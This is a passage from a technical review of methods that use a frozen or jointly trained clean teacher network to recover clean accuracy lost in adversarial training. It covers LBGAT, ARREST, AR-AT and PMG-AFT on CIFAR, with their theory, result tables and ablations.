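Both accuracies improved for both kinds of robust training, but the trade-off didn't disappear as it does in the theorem. Ordinary training with the same extra images reaches 96.4% clean accuracy, compared with 91.8% for robust training, so robust training still lowered clean accuracy by 4.6 points. At 2/255, with a smaller network, robust self-training reached 95.15% clean accuracy, above the 94.63% of ordinary training, but that ordinary network was trained without the extra images.

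The table doesn't separate the teacher's contribution from that of the additional images. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) separated the two for the TRADES version in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*. They trained one student on the 500,000 images with labels from a teacher that had 96.0% clean accuracy, and another on the same images with only the TRADES matching term, whose target is the student's own clean output. The student with the teacher's labels reached 89.7% clean accuracy, and 62.5% under a 40-step PGD attack with five restarts at 8/255. The student without them reached 83.2% and 56.5%, little better under attack than TRADES without extra images and slightly worse on clean images.

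That is better evidence for a frozen target than the comparison by Uesato and colleagues, because here the two students saw the same images. Carmon and colleagues suggest that a robust network never becomes accurate enough on clean images to provide good targets for its own training.

### When no student can match the teacher

Matching embeddings has a hard limit, which follows from the triangle inequality, like the bound on drift. Take two natural images, x₁ and x₂, so similar that a third image z lies within the perturbation limit of both. This happens whenever no pixel value differs between them by more than 2ε, because the image halfway between them is then within ε of each. Let t₁ and t₂ be the teacher's embeddings of the two images, and L₁ and L₂ their worst-case squared distances in FARE's loss. An attacker can turn either image into z, so the student's embedding of z is at most √L₁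 from t₁ and at most √L₂ from t₂. Therefore

$$\|t_1 - t_2\|_2 \;\le\; \|t_1-\phi(z)\|_2 + \|\phi(z)-t_2\|_2 \;\le\; \sqrt{L_1}+\sqrt{L_2}$$

At least one of the two losses must be $\|t_1-t_2\|_2^2/4$ or more. This holds for a student of any size, trained on any amount of data. In the earlier example with two-number embeddings, the teacher's embedding was (3, 4) and L was 1.25. If a second image has the teacher embedding (0, 5) and its allowed set overlaps with the first image's, the two teacher embeddings are 3.16 apart, so the second image's loss is at least (3.16 − 1.12)² = 4.2.

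The bound depends on the teacher only through its embeddings of natural images, so the teacher's output can vary wildly at points between those images without making the student's task impossible. The task becomes impossible when natural images lie within 2ε of each other and the teacher embeds them far apart.

*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) measured how close images of different classes come to each other in four datasets. The distance between two images is the largest difference in any one pixel value. The table converts the paper's figures to steps out of 255. Restricted ImageNet contains a subset of ImageNet's classes, and MNIST contains handwritten digits.

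| Dataset | Limit ε | Allowed sets overlap up to 2ε | Closest training images of different classes | Closest test and training images of different classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 25.5/255 | 51/255 | 188/255 | 207/255 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 16/255 | 54/255 | 56/255 |
| SVHN | 8/255 | 16/255 | 24/255 | 28/255 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 1.3/255 | 2.6/255 | 46/255 | 57/255 |

No pair in the table is close enough for an overlap. This also holds for Restricted ImageNet at 4/255, the usual limit on ImageNet today, where an overlap requires a distance of at most 8/255. Yang and colleagues also prove that if classes are at least 2r apart, some classifier is perfectly accurate and robust up to r. It gives each image the class of the nearest possible image. An image that has moved by at most r is still within r of its own class and at least r from every other, so its predicted class doesn't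 change.

But that classifier requires every possible image of every class, while the measurements cover only finite samples. Yang and colleagues also set aside a few noisy or duplicate images, including an SVHN image that appears with two different labels. No classifier can get both labels right, but a teacher gives both copies the same embedding, so matching the teacher isn't a problem there.

Their measurements also leave out pairs from the same class, which matter for a student that has to reproduce embeddings, though not for a classifier. A teacher usually gives two nearly identical photographs of the same dog similar embeddings, but small changes to an image can greatly change an undefended encoder's embedding, and the distances between classes don't limit this.

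For classification, then, overlap is unlikely to explain why robust networks lose accuracy on these datasets. Yang and colleagues found large gaps between training and test accuracy for adversarial training, TRADES and robust self-training. Dropout, which switches off random units during training to reduce overfitting, narrowed the gaps for the last two. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also argues that the difficulty is learning robust classifiers that generalise to new images, and stresses the importance of the amount of training data.

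### The student copies mistakes too

A student that matched its teacher perfectly would have exactly the teacher's clean accuracy. If the teacher mistakes a deer for a horse, the student learns to make the same mistake for every allowed change to that photograph. Training on labels, as in ARREST, can correct some of these errors, but FARE trains without labels.

Replacing true labels with an accurate teacher's predictions lowers the student's accuracy only slightly. Carmon and colleagues removed the labels from 531,000 extra SVHN images and replaced them with the predictions of a classifier that was 96.6% accurate on the test set. The student reached 97.1% clean accuracy and 86.0% accuracy under PGD at 4/255. Training with the true labels gave 97.5% and 86.4%, and training without the extra images gave 94.7% and 75.3%. Uesato and colleagues found a similar result on CIFAR-10, where unlabelled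 images gave over 95% of the gain in robust accuracy that the same number of labelled images gave.

Even a poor teacher can be useful. When Carmon and colleagues trained the CIFAR-10 teacher on only 2,000 labelled images, the student's accuracy under PGD at 8/255 was about 2 points below the accuracy of the best network trained on all 50,000 labels. The student's clean accuracy was slightly higher than the teacher's. The setup slightly favours the poor teacher, because the classifier that selected the extra images was trained on all the labels.

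Their theory explains how a student can outdo its teacher, using two classes whose inputs scatter around opposite points, μ and −μ. The teacher is a simple average of labelled examples and may be wrong on up to a third of inputs. With enough unlabelled inputs, a student that averages the teacher's labels in the same way has an expected error under attack of at most 0.1%. The wrong labels cancel only some of the right ones, so the student's average still points along μ, while the noise in individual inputs averages out. This works only if the teacher's mistakes are scattered. If a teacher always confuses two breeds of dog, more photographs of them won't help.

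The teacher's confidence may be a separate problem. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) analyses a two-layer student network that learns from a robust teacher but can't learn some training examples properly. If the teacher is confident about these examples, the student memorises their noise, which eventually overpowers the robust signal it has learned. An uncertain teacher suppresses this memorisation. The proof doesn't cover undefended teachers, but a network that has fitted nearly all its training images is usually confident about nearly all of them. If the result carries over, training a student on such a network's class probabilities for those same images is risky.

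### The teacher may rely on patterns an attacker can change

Even when natural images are far apart, the teacher's output may depend on details that the student can't rely on. Yang and colleagues describe an example of this by Tsipras and colleagues. One input feature equals the class label, with a small probability of being flipped. Each of the many other features follows a bell curve centred on r for one class and on −r for the other. A classifier can learn little about the class from any one of these, but can identify it almost perfectly from all of them together. An attacker who can shift every feature by 2r can make these features look like those of the opposite class.

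An ordinary teacher uses the weak features, which the attacker controls, but a robust student has to rely on the strong one. Suppose the teacher always outputs the correct label, +1 or −1, while the strong feature is wrong 5% of the time. The student's best guess from that feature is +0.9 or −0.9, which leaves an average squared distance of 0.19 from the teacher's output. More data can't reduce this error, because the missing information is in the weak features.

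The two classes overlap in this example, unlike the image classes that Yang and colleagues measured. In real photographs, a student could in principle find other cues that survive the attack, but the distances between classes don't establish whether it can learn to use them from a limited number of images.

### A network of fixed size

The student usually has the same number of weights as its teacher, and robustness may need more. Raghunathan and colleagues doubt that network size explains the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy in general, since deep networks can fit even randomly labelled images. But their smaller network, a Wide ResNet-40-2, could fit attacked CIFAR-10 images only at small perturbation limits, so they ran it at 1/255 and 2/255 instead of 8/255.

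*The Cost of Robustness* (2025) estimates how many parameters a network with ReLU units, a standard building block, needs to fit any N labelled points and keep the same answer within a certain radius of each. Let ρ be that radius divided by half the smallest distance between points with different labels, and d the number of values in an input. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the following numbers of parameters are enough:

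- about $\sqrt{N}$ when ρ is at most $1/(5N\sqrt{d})$, the same as without any robustness
- about $N d^{1/4}\rho^{1/2}$ when ρ is between that value and $1/(5\sqrt{d})$
- about $N d^2\rho^4$ when ρ is larger

In the last range, doubling the radius multiplies the estimate by sixteen. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so this range begins at a ρ of about 0.004. If the formula applies to distances measured per pixel, a perturbation limit of 8/255 and classes 54/255 apart give a ρ of about 0.30, which is within this range.

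The extra parameters need not make the network much wider. *Logarithmic Width Suffices for Robust Memorization* (2025) proves that the width only has to grow with the logarithm of the number of training points, even if the radius stays the same as points are added. Both results cover only fitting labels on the training points, so they don't guarantee accuracy on new images or that training will find the right weights. A student that matches embeddings has to reproduce hundreds of numbers for each image, so it may need an even larger network. If the student is too small to fit both clean and attacked images, adjusting λ can only move error between them.

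## How well does it work for image classifiers?

On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, guidance from an undefended network recovers part of the clean accuracy that adversarial training loses, usually without lowering robust accuracy. It is less clear how much of the gain comes from freezing that network. Of the two best-known methods, LBGAT trains the undefended network alongside the robust one, while ARREST keeps it frozen but also starts the robust network from its weights and replaces some of the training images.

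### LBGAT: a guide that keeps learning

Cui, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Learnable Boundary Guided Adversarial Training*, wanted a robust network to take over the class boundaries of an accurate one. They trained it so that its logits for an attacked image match a clean network's logits for the unmodified image. In their simpler version, BGAT, the clean network is a frozen clean teacher. In LBGAT, the version they recommend, the clean network isn't frozen. Both networks start from random weights and learn together:

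$$\min_{\theta,\,\theta^*}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\mathrm{MSE}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, g_{\theta^*}(x)\big) + \beta\, L_{\text{CE}}\big(g_{\theta^*}(x),\,y\big)\Big]$$

Here f is the robust network, g is the clean one, and MSE is the mean squared difference between their logits. The weight β is 1. f has no label loss, so labels affect it only through g. The MSE loss updates g as well as f, which moves g towards logits that a robust network can reproduce, while the label loss keeps g accurate.

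The table compares both versions with ordinary adversarial training. The robust network is a WideResNet-34-10, and the attack is 20-step PGD with a perturbation limit of 0.031, just under 8/255.

| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, PGD | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 86.82% | 52.87% | 60.90% | 27.46% |
| BGAT (frozen teacher) | 89.00% | 55.40% | 67.72% | 30.20% |
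| LBGAT (learning guide) | 87.08% | 56.60% | 66.29% | 34.30% |

The frozen teacher kept more clean accuracy, and the learning guide gave more robustness. But the last two rows also differ in the models used. BGAT's teacher was an ensemble of a WideResNet and an InceptionResNetV2, while LBGAT's guide was a single ResNet-18. Robustness was also measured only with PGD.

Cui and colleagues ran AutoAttack on a variant designed to combine LBGAT with TRADES, but with the weight of the TRADES term set to zero. This makes its loss the same as LBGAT's, so the two presumably differ in how they attack images during training. On CIFAR-10, the variant reached 88.22% clean accuracy and 52.86% under AutoAttack at a perturbation size of 0.031, against 84.92% and 52.64% for TRADES. On CIFAR-100, it reached 70.03% and 27.05%, against 56.50% and 26.87%.

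The large gain of 13.5 points in clean accuracy at equal robustness is only partly due to the heavy weight of 6 that TRADES put on its matching term. With a weight of 1, TRADES reached 62.37% clean accuracy on CIFAR-100, but its AutoAttack accuracy fell to 22.24%.

Cui and colleagues think the logits help because they contain information about how classes relate. An ordinary network may mistake a dog for a cat, while an attacker can make a robust network mistake it for a truck. This explanation would fit the larger gain on CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many classes as CIFAR-10 and only 500 training images for each. They also found that a label loss for the robust network lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy under 20-step PGD from 57.55% to 55.50% and left clean accuracy almost unchanged.

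Waseda, Chang and Echizen (2024) largely reproduced LBGAT's published results in *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off*, training it five times with the official code. On CIFAR-10, it averaged 88.19% clean accuracy and 52.56% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, very close to the published figures. On CIFAR-100, it averaged 68.17% and 26.92%. That clean accuracy is about 2 points below the published figure, but more than 10 points above their own run of TRADES, which was equally robust.

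### ARREST, step by step

ARREST is a more direct test of the frozen teacher in fine-tuning. Suzuki and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Train a network on unmodified images for 100 epochs (passes through the training set). Freeze one copy as the teacher and use another as the student.
2. For each image, measure the clean-input drift as an angular distance. The latent representation comes from the penultimate layer, just before the network averages it over the picture.
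3. If the drift is no larger than a threshold τ, attack the image with ten PGD steps of 2/255 within a limit of 8/255. If it is larger, add uniform random noise of up to 8/255 instead.
4. Update the student on the cross-entropy for the altered image plus λ = 50 times the matching loss.

Steps 2 to 4 run for 20 epochs. Only the first 10 use the noise, because Suzuki and colleagues wanted to lose as little robustness as possible.

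The matching loss has a weight of 50, so it dominates when the student's representations are far from the teacher's. Two representations 30° apart have an angular distance of 0.134, which adds 6.7 to the loss, while a ten-class network that guesses at random has a cross-entropy of 2.3. The main results also use 30° as the threshold, so τ is 0.134. When the student's representation of a clean image is within 30° of the teacher's, the student trains on an attacked version of that image. Otherwise, it trains on a noisy version. Raising τ increases robustness but reduces clean accuracy.

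### Why clean images failed as replacements

The noise step borrows replay from continual learning, where a network learning a new task also trains on examples from the old one. When Suzuki and colleagues replaced the noise with clean images, the obvious choice for replay, the student's clean accuracy stayed high but its robustness did not improve during fine-tuning.

Their explanation is that clean and attacked images produce differently distributed representations, which makes it hard to train on a mixture, and the student ends up learning to represent only the clean images. They argue that the representations of noisy images lie between the two. When they plotted an undefended network's representations of 100 dog photographs, the noisy versions were close to the clean ones but shifted slightly towards the attacked ones.

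Random noise is far weaker than an attack. If a linear score gives each of a CIFAR image's 3,072 values a weight of +1 or −1, an attacker who moves every value by 8 in the worst direction changes the score by 24,576. Uniform noise of up to 8 per value mostly cancels out and typically changes the score by about 256, roughly a hundred times less.

Waseda and colleagues describe a possible cause of such a mismatch. Many image networks contain batch normalization layers, which rescale their inputs using a running mean and variance. If clean and attacked images pass through the same layers, these statistics come from a mixture of the two and fit neither well.

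In one experiment, a ResNet-18 used separate normalization layers for clean and attacked images during training and shared all other weights. With the layers for attacked images, the network had 87.93% clean accuracy and 52.13% accuracy under 20-step PGD at 8/255. With the layers for clean images, it had 92.84% and 1.98%. Changing only the normalization layers can therefore remove nearly all of a network's robustness. But this doesn't fully explain ARREST's result, because noisy images are so similar to clean ones that they should cause much the same problem.

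### What each part contributes

Suzuki and colleagues added the parts of ARREST one at a time on CIFAR-10. The table gives clean accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 for two architectures.

| Training | WideResNet-34-10, clean | WideResNet-34-10, AutoAttack | ResNet-18, clean | ResNet-18, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 95.37% | 0% | 94.53% | 0% |
| Adversarial training from scratch | 87.14% | 44.04% | 84.71% | 44.19% |
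| Adversarial fine-tuning alone | 87.54% | 48.74% | 84.08% | 45.36% |
| Fine-tuning with distillation | 88.52% | 50.20% | 85.11% | 46.01% |
| Fine-tuning with noisy images | 88.94% | 48.63% | 85.52% | 45.29% |
| ARREST (both) | 90.24% | 50.20% | 86.63% | 46.14% |

For the WideResNet, starting from the ordinary network instead of random weights adds 4.70 points of robust accuracy and 0.40 of clean accuracy. Distillation, meaning the matching loss, adds another 1.46 and 0.98. The noisy images then add 1.72 points of clean accuracy and no robustness. About three quarters of the gain in robustness therefore comes from the starting point, while most of the gain in clean accuracy comes from distillation and the noisy images. Both of these use the teacher, since the noise step needs the teacher's representation to measure the drift.

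Adversarial training from scratch loses 8.23 points of clean accuracy, and the complete method recovers 3.10 of them (38%). For the ResNet-18, it recovers 1.92 of 9.82 points (about 20%).

The gain from the starting point is the least certain of these numbers. Suzuki and colleagues took the WideResNet baseline's accuracies from RobustBench instead of training the network themselves. When Waseda and colleagues trained the same architecture from scratch, they got 86.06% clean accuracy and 46.26% under AutoAttack, which would cut the gain in robustness from 4.70 points to 2.48. A WideResNet twice as wide, which Rice and colleagues trained from scratch, is more robust than the complete ARREST, with 85.34% clean accuracy and 53.42% under AutoAttack according to an appendix to the LBGAT paper by Cui and colleagues. Networks often overfit during adversarial training, and a 20-epoch run probably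 gives them less time to do so, so part of the apparent benefit of the starting point may come from the short schedule.

The estimate of distillation's effect is more reliable, because the runs with and without it use the same starting point and schedule. Suzuki and colleagues don't report how much their results vary between runs. Waseda and colleagues tested similar methods on the same architecture and found standard deviations of 0.1 to 0.2 points for clean accuracy and 0.3 to 0.5 for AutoAttack accuracy. The gains from distillation are well above these deviations. Distillation also helped the ResNet-18, adding 1.03 points of clean accuracy and 0.65 of robust accuracy.

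### Does staying close to the teacher explain the gain?

Suzuki and colleagues also measured how similar each student's representations of clean CIFAR-10 test images are to those of the ordinary network.

| Training | Cosine similarity to the ordinary network |
|---|---|
| Adversarial training from scratch | 0.255 |
| Adversarial fine-tuning alone | 0.753 |
| Fine-tuning with distillation | 0.894 |
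| Fine-tuning with noisy images | 0.764 |
| ARREST (both) | 0.901 |

Clean accuracy and similarity to the original model's representation don't rise together, although the paper concludes that preserving the representation leads to higher clean accuracy. Fine-tuning alone triples the similarity but changes clean accuracy by less than a percentage point on either architecture. Noisy images barely increase the similarity, yet they improve clean accuracy more than distillation does.

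The low similarity for training from scratch may also have little to do with robustness. Two networks that start from different random weights need not store the same feature at the same position in the vector, so two ordinary networks could also have a low similarity. The table has no such pair for comparison.

The choice of target has a clearer effect. Suzuki and colleagues tried the logits, which did slightly worse than the latent representation, and an attention map, which sums the absolute values of all features at each location in the image. The map shows where the network responds strongly, but not which features respond. The table gives the results for the WideResNet, without noisy images.

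| Target from the frozen teacher | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None (fine-tuning alone) | 87.54% | 48.74% |
| Logits | 87.45% | 49.62% |
| Attention map | 87.70% | 49.05% |
| Latent representation | 88.52% | 50.20% |

Clean accuracy improved noticeably only when the student matched the full representation. Suzuki and colleagues think the other targets constrain the student too weakly. But their logit version kept the label loss on attacked images, and Cui and colleagues found that combining this loss with logit matching lowered robustness. The test may therefore underestimate how well logit matching works, and in PMG-AFT's results on CLIP, matching the output worked better than matching the representation.

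### Comparison with other defences

Suzuki and colleagues compared ARREST with plain adversarial training and the four strongest methods in their survey. LAS-AT learns to choose its training attacks, AWP also trains against small worst-case changes to the weights, and S²O uses statistics of the weights. All AutoAttack results use a perturbation limit of 8/255.

| Method | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, AutoAttack |
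|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 87.14% | 44.04% | 59.59% | 22.86% |
| LAS-AT | 86.23% | 53.58% | 61.80% | 29.03% |
| AWP | 85.57% | 54.04% | 60.38% | 28.86% |
| S²O | 85.67% | 54.10% | 63.40% | 27.60% |
| LBGAT | 88.22% | 52.18% | 70.25% | 26.73% |
| ARREST | 90.24% | 50.20% | 73.05% | 24.32% |

ARREST has the highest clean accuracy on both datasets, but every method except plain adversarial training is more robust than ARREST. On CIFAR-10, its clean accuracy is 2.02 points higher than LBGAT's and its robust accuracy is 1.98 points lower. The sum of the two accuracies is nearly the same for both methods, 140.44 for ARREST and 140.40 for LBGAT, although ARREST ranks first on a trade-off score that Suzuki and colleagues devised.

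On CIFAR-10, ARREST's clean accuracy is 4.67 points higher than AWP's, and its robust accuracy is 3.84 points lower. It would therefore classify more images correctly than AWP as long as an attacker altered fewer than about 55% of them. On CIFAR-100, its clean accuracy is 12.67 points higher and its robust accuracy is 4.54 points lower, which raises that threshold to about 74%. Suzuki and colleagues report that adding AWP to ARREST improves robustness and lowers clean accuracy only slightly.

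### Similar results without a separate teacher

Waseda and colleagues offer an explanation of why a separate teacher helps. Let z be a network's representation of a clean image and z′ its representation of the attacked version. A loss that matches them to each other has two halves:

$$\mathrm{Dist}(z',z) = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big[\mathrm{Dist}\big(z',\mathrm{sg}(z)\big) + \mathrm{Dist}\big(\mathrm{sg}(z'),z\big)\Big]$$

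Here sg (stop-gradient) means the optimiser treats a value as constant. The term with sg(z) pulls the attacked representation towards the clean one, as intended, but the term with sg(z′) pulls the clean representation towards the attacked one. When Waseda and colleagues minimised only this harmful second term, its gradient strongly opposed that of the classification loss. A frozen teacher removes the term because the teacher's representation can't move. The teacher is a separate network, so it also has its own normalization layers.

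AR-AT gets both effects within a single network. It passes the attacked representation through a small extra network, then matches the output to sg(z). During training, it uses separate normalization layers for clean and attacked images.

With a WideResNet-34-10 on CIFAR-10, the matching loss alone gave 86.25% clean accuracy and 41.17% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. Adding the stop-gradient raised these to 86.60% and 42.04%, adding separate normalization instead raised them to 87.13% and 47.31%, and adding both raised them to 88.27% and 47.98%. Most of the added robustness therefore came from separate normalization.

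Averaged over five runs, the complete AR-AT reached 90.89% clean accuracy and 50.77% AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10, and 72.51% and 24.18% on CIFAR-100. These results are nearly the same as ARREST's, although AR-AT has no teacher and starts from random weights. When Waseda and colleagues also averaged the network's weights over training, AutoAttack accuracy rose to 54.03% on CIFAR-10 and 27.31% on CIFAR-100, and clean accuracy hardly changed.

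The match suggests that a frozen teacher helps mainly because attacked images can't disturb its representation of the clean ones, and less because it has learned anything a network trained from scratch couldn't. Waseda and colleagues add some support for this. When they made the same two changes to TRADES on a ResNet-18, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 81.25% to 85.62% with no loss of robustness. That is about LBGAT's level, but similar scores don't prove a common cause.

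Cui and colleagues had already tried sharing weights between LBGAT's two networks, with separate normalization layers, but on CIFAR-100 clean accuracy fell from 70.03% to 64.89% and AutoAttack accuracy from 27.05% to 24.02%. Sharing may have hurt because LBGAT, unlike AR-AT, lets the matching loss change the clean representation.

AR-AT in its present form needs batch normalization, which transformers usually don't have. ARREST's matching loss doesn't need batch normalization. But ARREST has no official code, so Waseda and colleagues copied its results from the original paper instead of rerunning the experiments.

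### Newer methods with a clean teacher

Several recent methods combine an undefended teacher with a robust one, often to train a small student. *CIARD* (2025), for example, uses an undefended ResNet-56 that has 93.18% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 but zero accuracy under three of the four attacks listed for it. Its robust teacher, a WideResNet-34-10 trained with TRADES, has 84.92% clean accuracy.

*MMARD* (2025) reports that adding a clean teacher significantly raises the student's clean accuracy, in a trade-off with robustness. In *Improving the Robustness/Accuracy Tradeoff Against Adversarial Attacks Using Information Bottleneck Distillation*, Takahashi and Takeishi (2026) added a clean teacher to a method that had used only a robust one. Clean accuracy rose on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and accuracy on attacked images stayed similar. These results suggest that a clean teacher helps clean accuracy,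 but they can't show what it achieves alone.

*AdaGAT* (2025) follows LBGAT in training a small guide together with the robust network, so its guide isn't frozen either. It reports that a WideResNet-34-10 becomes more robust when the guide's accuracy stays within a certain range. The most accurate guide may therefore not be the best one, which fits with LBGAT being more robust than BGAT.

The clearest evidence against undefended teachers comes from certified training, which produces networks whose robustness a program can prove for individual images. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) trains a student on a teacher's features and concludes, from tests with ordinarily trained teachers on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, that a robust teacher is a key requirement. In the same experiments, giving the teacher the clean image, as ARREST does, worked better than giving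 it the attacked one, even though the teacher was robust. Certified training may need a robust teacher because the student's features must stay stable under everything the proof allows for, which can be more than a real attack could do. Features that an undefended network computes from fragile details would then be especially hard to match.

### Larger images

ARREST's published results cover only the two CIFAR datasets. Cui and colleagues also tested LBGAT on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, but shrank the images to 32 by 32 pixels. LBGAT without the TRADES term reached 47.80% clean accuracy and 14.31% accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack with a perturbation limit of 0.031, compared with 38.51% and 13.48% for TRADES.

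The result was worse at a higher resolution. Waseda and colleagues tested LBGAT on Imagenette, which has 9,469 training images at 160 by 160 pixels from ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes. LBGAT reached 80.80% clean accuracy and 50.42% under AutoAttack at 8/255, compared with 84.58% and 52.25% for plain adversarial training. They had to cut LBGAT's learning rate to a tenth of its default because training became unstable, so poor tuning may partly explain the result. These papers report no results for LBGAT, ARREST or AR-AT on the full ImageNet, and the larger tests of a frozen clean teacher use CLIP.

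## How well does it work for CLIP when the training images are labelled?

CLIP is a harder test than CIFAR-10 because users expect it to recognise classes that never appear in the fine-tuning data. When fine-tuning uses labels, a frozen clean teacher recovers some of the clean accuracy that CLIP loses. The best-known method recovered almost 9 points in its developers' tests but about 2 in an independent rerun.

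### TeCoA and its fixed class names

Mao, Geng and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models*, asked whether robustness that CLIP learns on one dataset carries over to others. Their method, TeCoA, fine-tunes only the image encoder. The text encoder stays as it was, so the vector for each class name is a fixed point towards which training moves the images. In the form that *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) gives, the objective is

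$$\min_{\phi}\;\sum_{i}\;\max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\; -\log\frac{\exp\big(\psi(t_{y_i})^\top\phi(x_i+\delta_i)\big)}{\sum_k \exp\big(\psi(t_k)^\top\phi(x_i+\delta_i)\big)}$$

Here φ is the image encoder, ψ the text encoder, $t_k$ the text for class k and $y_i$ the correct class of image $x_i$. The fraction is the model's probability for the correct class, which the attack lowers and training raises again.

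In practice the products are cosines divided by a small constant, the temperature. With a temperature of 0.01, an image whose cosine is 0.30 with "dog" and 0.25 with "cat" gets scores of 30 and 25, which makes "dog" 99.3% likely. An attack that lowers the "dog" cosine by 0.03 and raises the "cat" cosine by 0.03 changes the prediction to "cat".

Mao and colleagues reported that TeCoA raised CLIP's robust accuracy by more than 31 points on average over ImageNet and 15 other datasets, after training with two PGD steps at 1/255. They also tried visual prompts, which train a small addition to the encoder's input and leave its weights unchanged. Fine-tuning worked better than prompts when the loss used class names, and worse when it didn't.

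### What TeCoA costs on other datasets

TeCoA has no teacher, and its loss depends on the image only through the scores for the training classes. The standard small test uses CLIP's ViT-B/32 encoder, whose embeddings have 512 numbers, and Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. An embedding can therefore move in at least 312 independent directions without changing the order of the 200 scores. The text embeddings for car models or types of food will usually have components in those directions, so these movements can sharply reduce accuracy on other datasets while hardly changing the training loss.

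Wang and colleagues fine-tuned this encoder on Tiny ImageNet for ten epochs and tested it on Tiny ImageNet and 15 other datasets. Average clean accuracy fell from 59.98% for the original CLIP to 46.99% for TeCoA. Fine-tuning on clean images alone lowered it to 54.76%, so about 40% of the loss came from training on one narrow dataset and the rest from training on attacked images. Adversarial fine-tuning also moved the encoder's weights further from the original than ordinary fine-tuning did.

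Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025), in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, repeated the training and found that the loss of clean accuracy depends heavily on the dataset. TeCoA lowered CLIP's clean accuracy from 96.40% to 87.40% on STL-10, which has ten broad classes such as "airplane" and "dog". On Food101 it fell from 83.88% to 29.98%, and on Stanford Cars from 52.02% to 20.91%.

Their explanation is that adversarial fine-tuning makes the encoder insensitive to small details. They added random noise n to clean images and measured how far the embedding moved relative to its length:

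$$\frac{\|\phi(x+n)-\phi(x)\|_2}{\|\phi(x)\|_2}$$

Adversarial fine-tuning reduced this ratio by orders of magnitude, and ordinary fine-tuning reduced it somewhat. An encoder that hardly reacts to small changes in pixels is hard to attack, but it may also miss the differences between two similar cars. This fits the large losses on Food101 and Stanford Cars, but it fits EuroSAT less well. Clean accuracy on EuroSAT's ten classes of satellite images fell from 42.59% to 16.58%, probably because these images look so unlike anything in Tiny ImageNet.

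### PMG-AFT's three terms

PMG-AFT, the method of Wang and colleagues, adds the original CLIP to TeCoA as a frozen teacher. Its loss is the sum of TeCoA's label loss and two KL divergences. The teacher term, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_{\text{adv}}\,\|\,P_{\text{ori-adv}})$, pulls the student's class probabilities for the attacked image towards the teacher's for the same image. The other, $L_{\text{clean}} = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_{\text{adv}}\,\|\,P_{\text{clean}})$, pulls them towards the student's own probabilities for the clean image. Wang and colleagues got the best results in their tests by weighting the three terms equally. All the probabilities are over the 200 class names of Tiny ImageNet, so the teacher term, like the label loss, does not directly constrain the student's predictions for other classes.

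The teacher receives an image that the attack has altered to fool the student, and it has no defence against such attacks. Whether the teacher helps depends on whether the attack fools it too. Suppose the classes are dog, cat and truck, and the image shows a dog. The table gives the sum of the label loss and the teacher term for a student that the attack fools, with probabilities (0.20, 0.70, 0.10), and for one that resists it, with (0.80, 0.15, 0.05).

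| Teacher's probabilities for the attacked image | Student falls for the attack | Student resists the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher is right: (0.80, 0.15, 0.05) | 1.61 + 0.87 = 2.48 | 0.22 + 0 = 0.22 |
| Teacher is fooled: (0.10, 0.85, 0.05) | 1.61 + 0.07 = 1.68 | 0.22 + 1.40 = 1.63 |

When the teacher is right, resisting the attack reduces the loss by 2.26. When the teacher is fooled, resisting the attack reduces the loss by only 0.05, because the teacher term grows almost as much as the label loss shrinks. The loss then barely favors making the student robust on that image.

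At the start of fine-tuning, the student is a copy of the teacher, so every attack that fools one fools the other, and the teacher term is zero. As the student changes, attacks computed for it will fool the teacher less often. The size of this drop determines how well the method works, but the ablation doesn't measure it.

Wang and colleagues chose this design so that the student would keep whatever general knowledge the original network's output contains. One advantage over giving the teacher only clean images is that the design keeps the student's output close to the teacher's at points around each image. With perturbations of at most 1/255, these points are so close to the clean image that the term also limits changes to the student's output on clean images, although the teacher never receives them.

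### Clean accuracy and the ablation

The table gives averages over the 16 datasets. Robust accuracy is against ten steps of PGD at 1/255.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 59.98% | 17.38% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 54.76% | 13.79% |
| TeCoA (label loss only) | 46.99% | 26.96% |
| Label loss and teacher term | 58.28% | 28.44% |
| PMG-AFT (all three terms) | 55.71% | 31.95% |

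The original CLIP's 17.38% is a sign that this attack was fairly weak, and robust accuracy under AutoAttack is far lower for every network.

The teacher term brings clean accuracy to within 1.70 points of the original CLIP, which is higher than ordinary fine-tuning on clean images achieves. It therefore prevents some of the forgetting that fine-tuning causes even without an attack. Adding $L_{\text{clean}}$ then lowers clean accuracy by about 2.6 points and raises robustness by 3.6 points. The ablation's rerun of the complete method gave similar results to the original run, with 55.72% clean and 32.04% robust accuracy. The loss of clean accuracy would be expected from Waseda and colleagues' argument about targets that move with the student, because training can reduce $L_{\text{clean}}$ by moving the clean output towards the attacked one.

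Most of the robustness that PMG-AFT adds to TeCoA appears when $L_{\text{clean}}$ is added. This loss needs no frozen network, so a simple TRADES-style fine-tuning of CLIP might have gained as much. The ablation doesn't test this, because it has no run with the label loss and $L_{\text{clean}}$ but no teacher.

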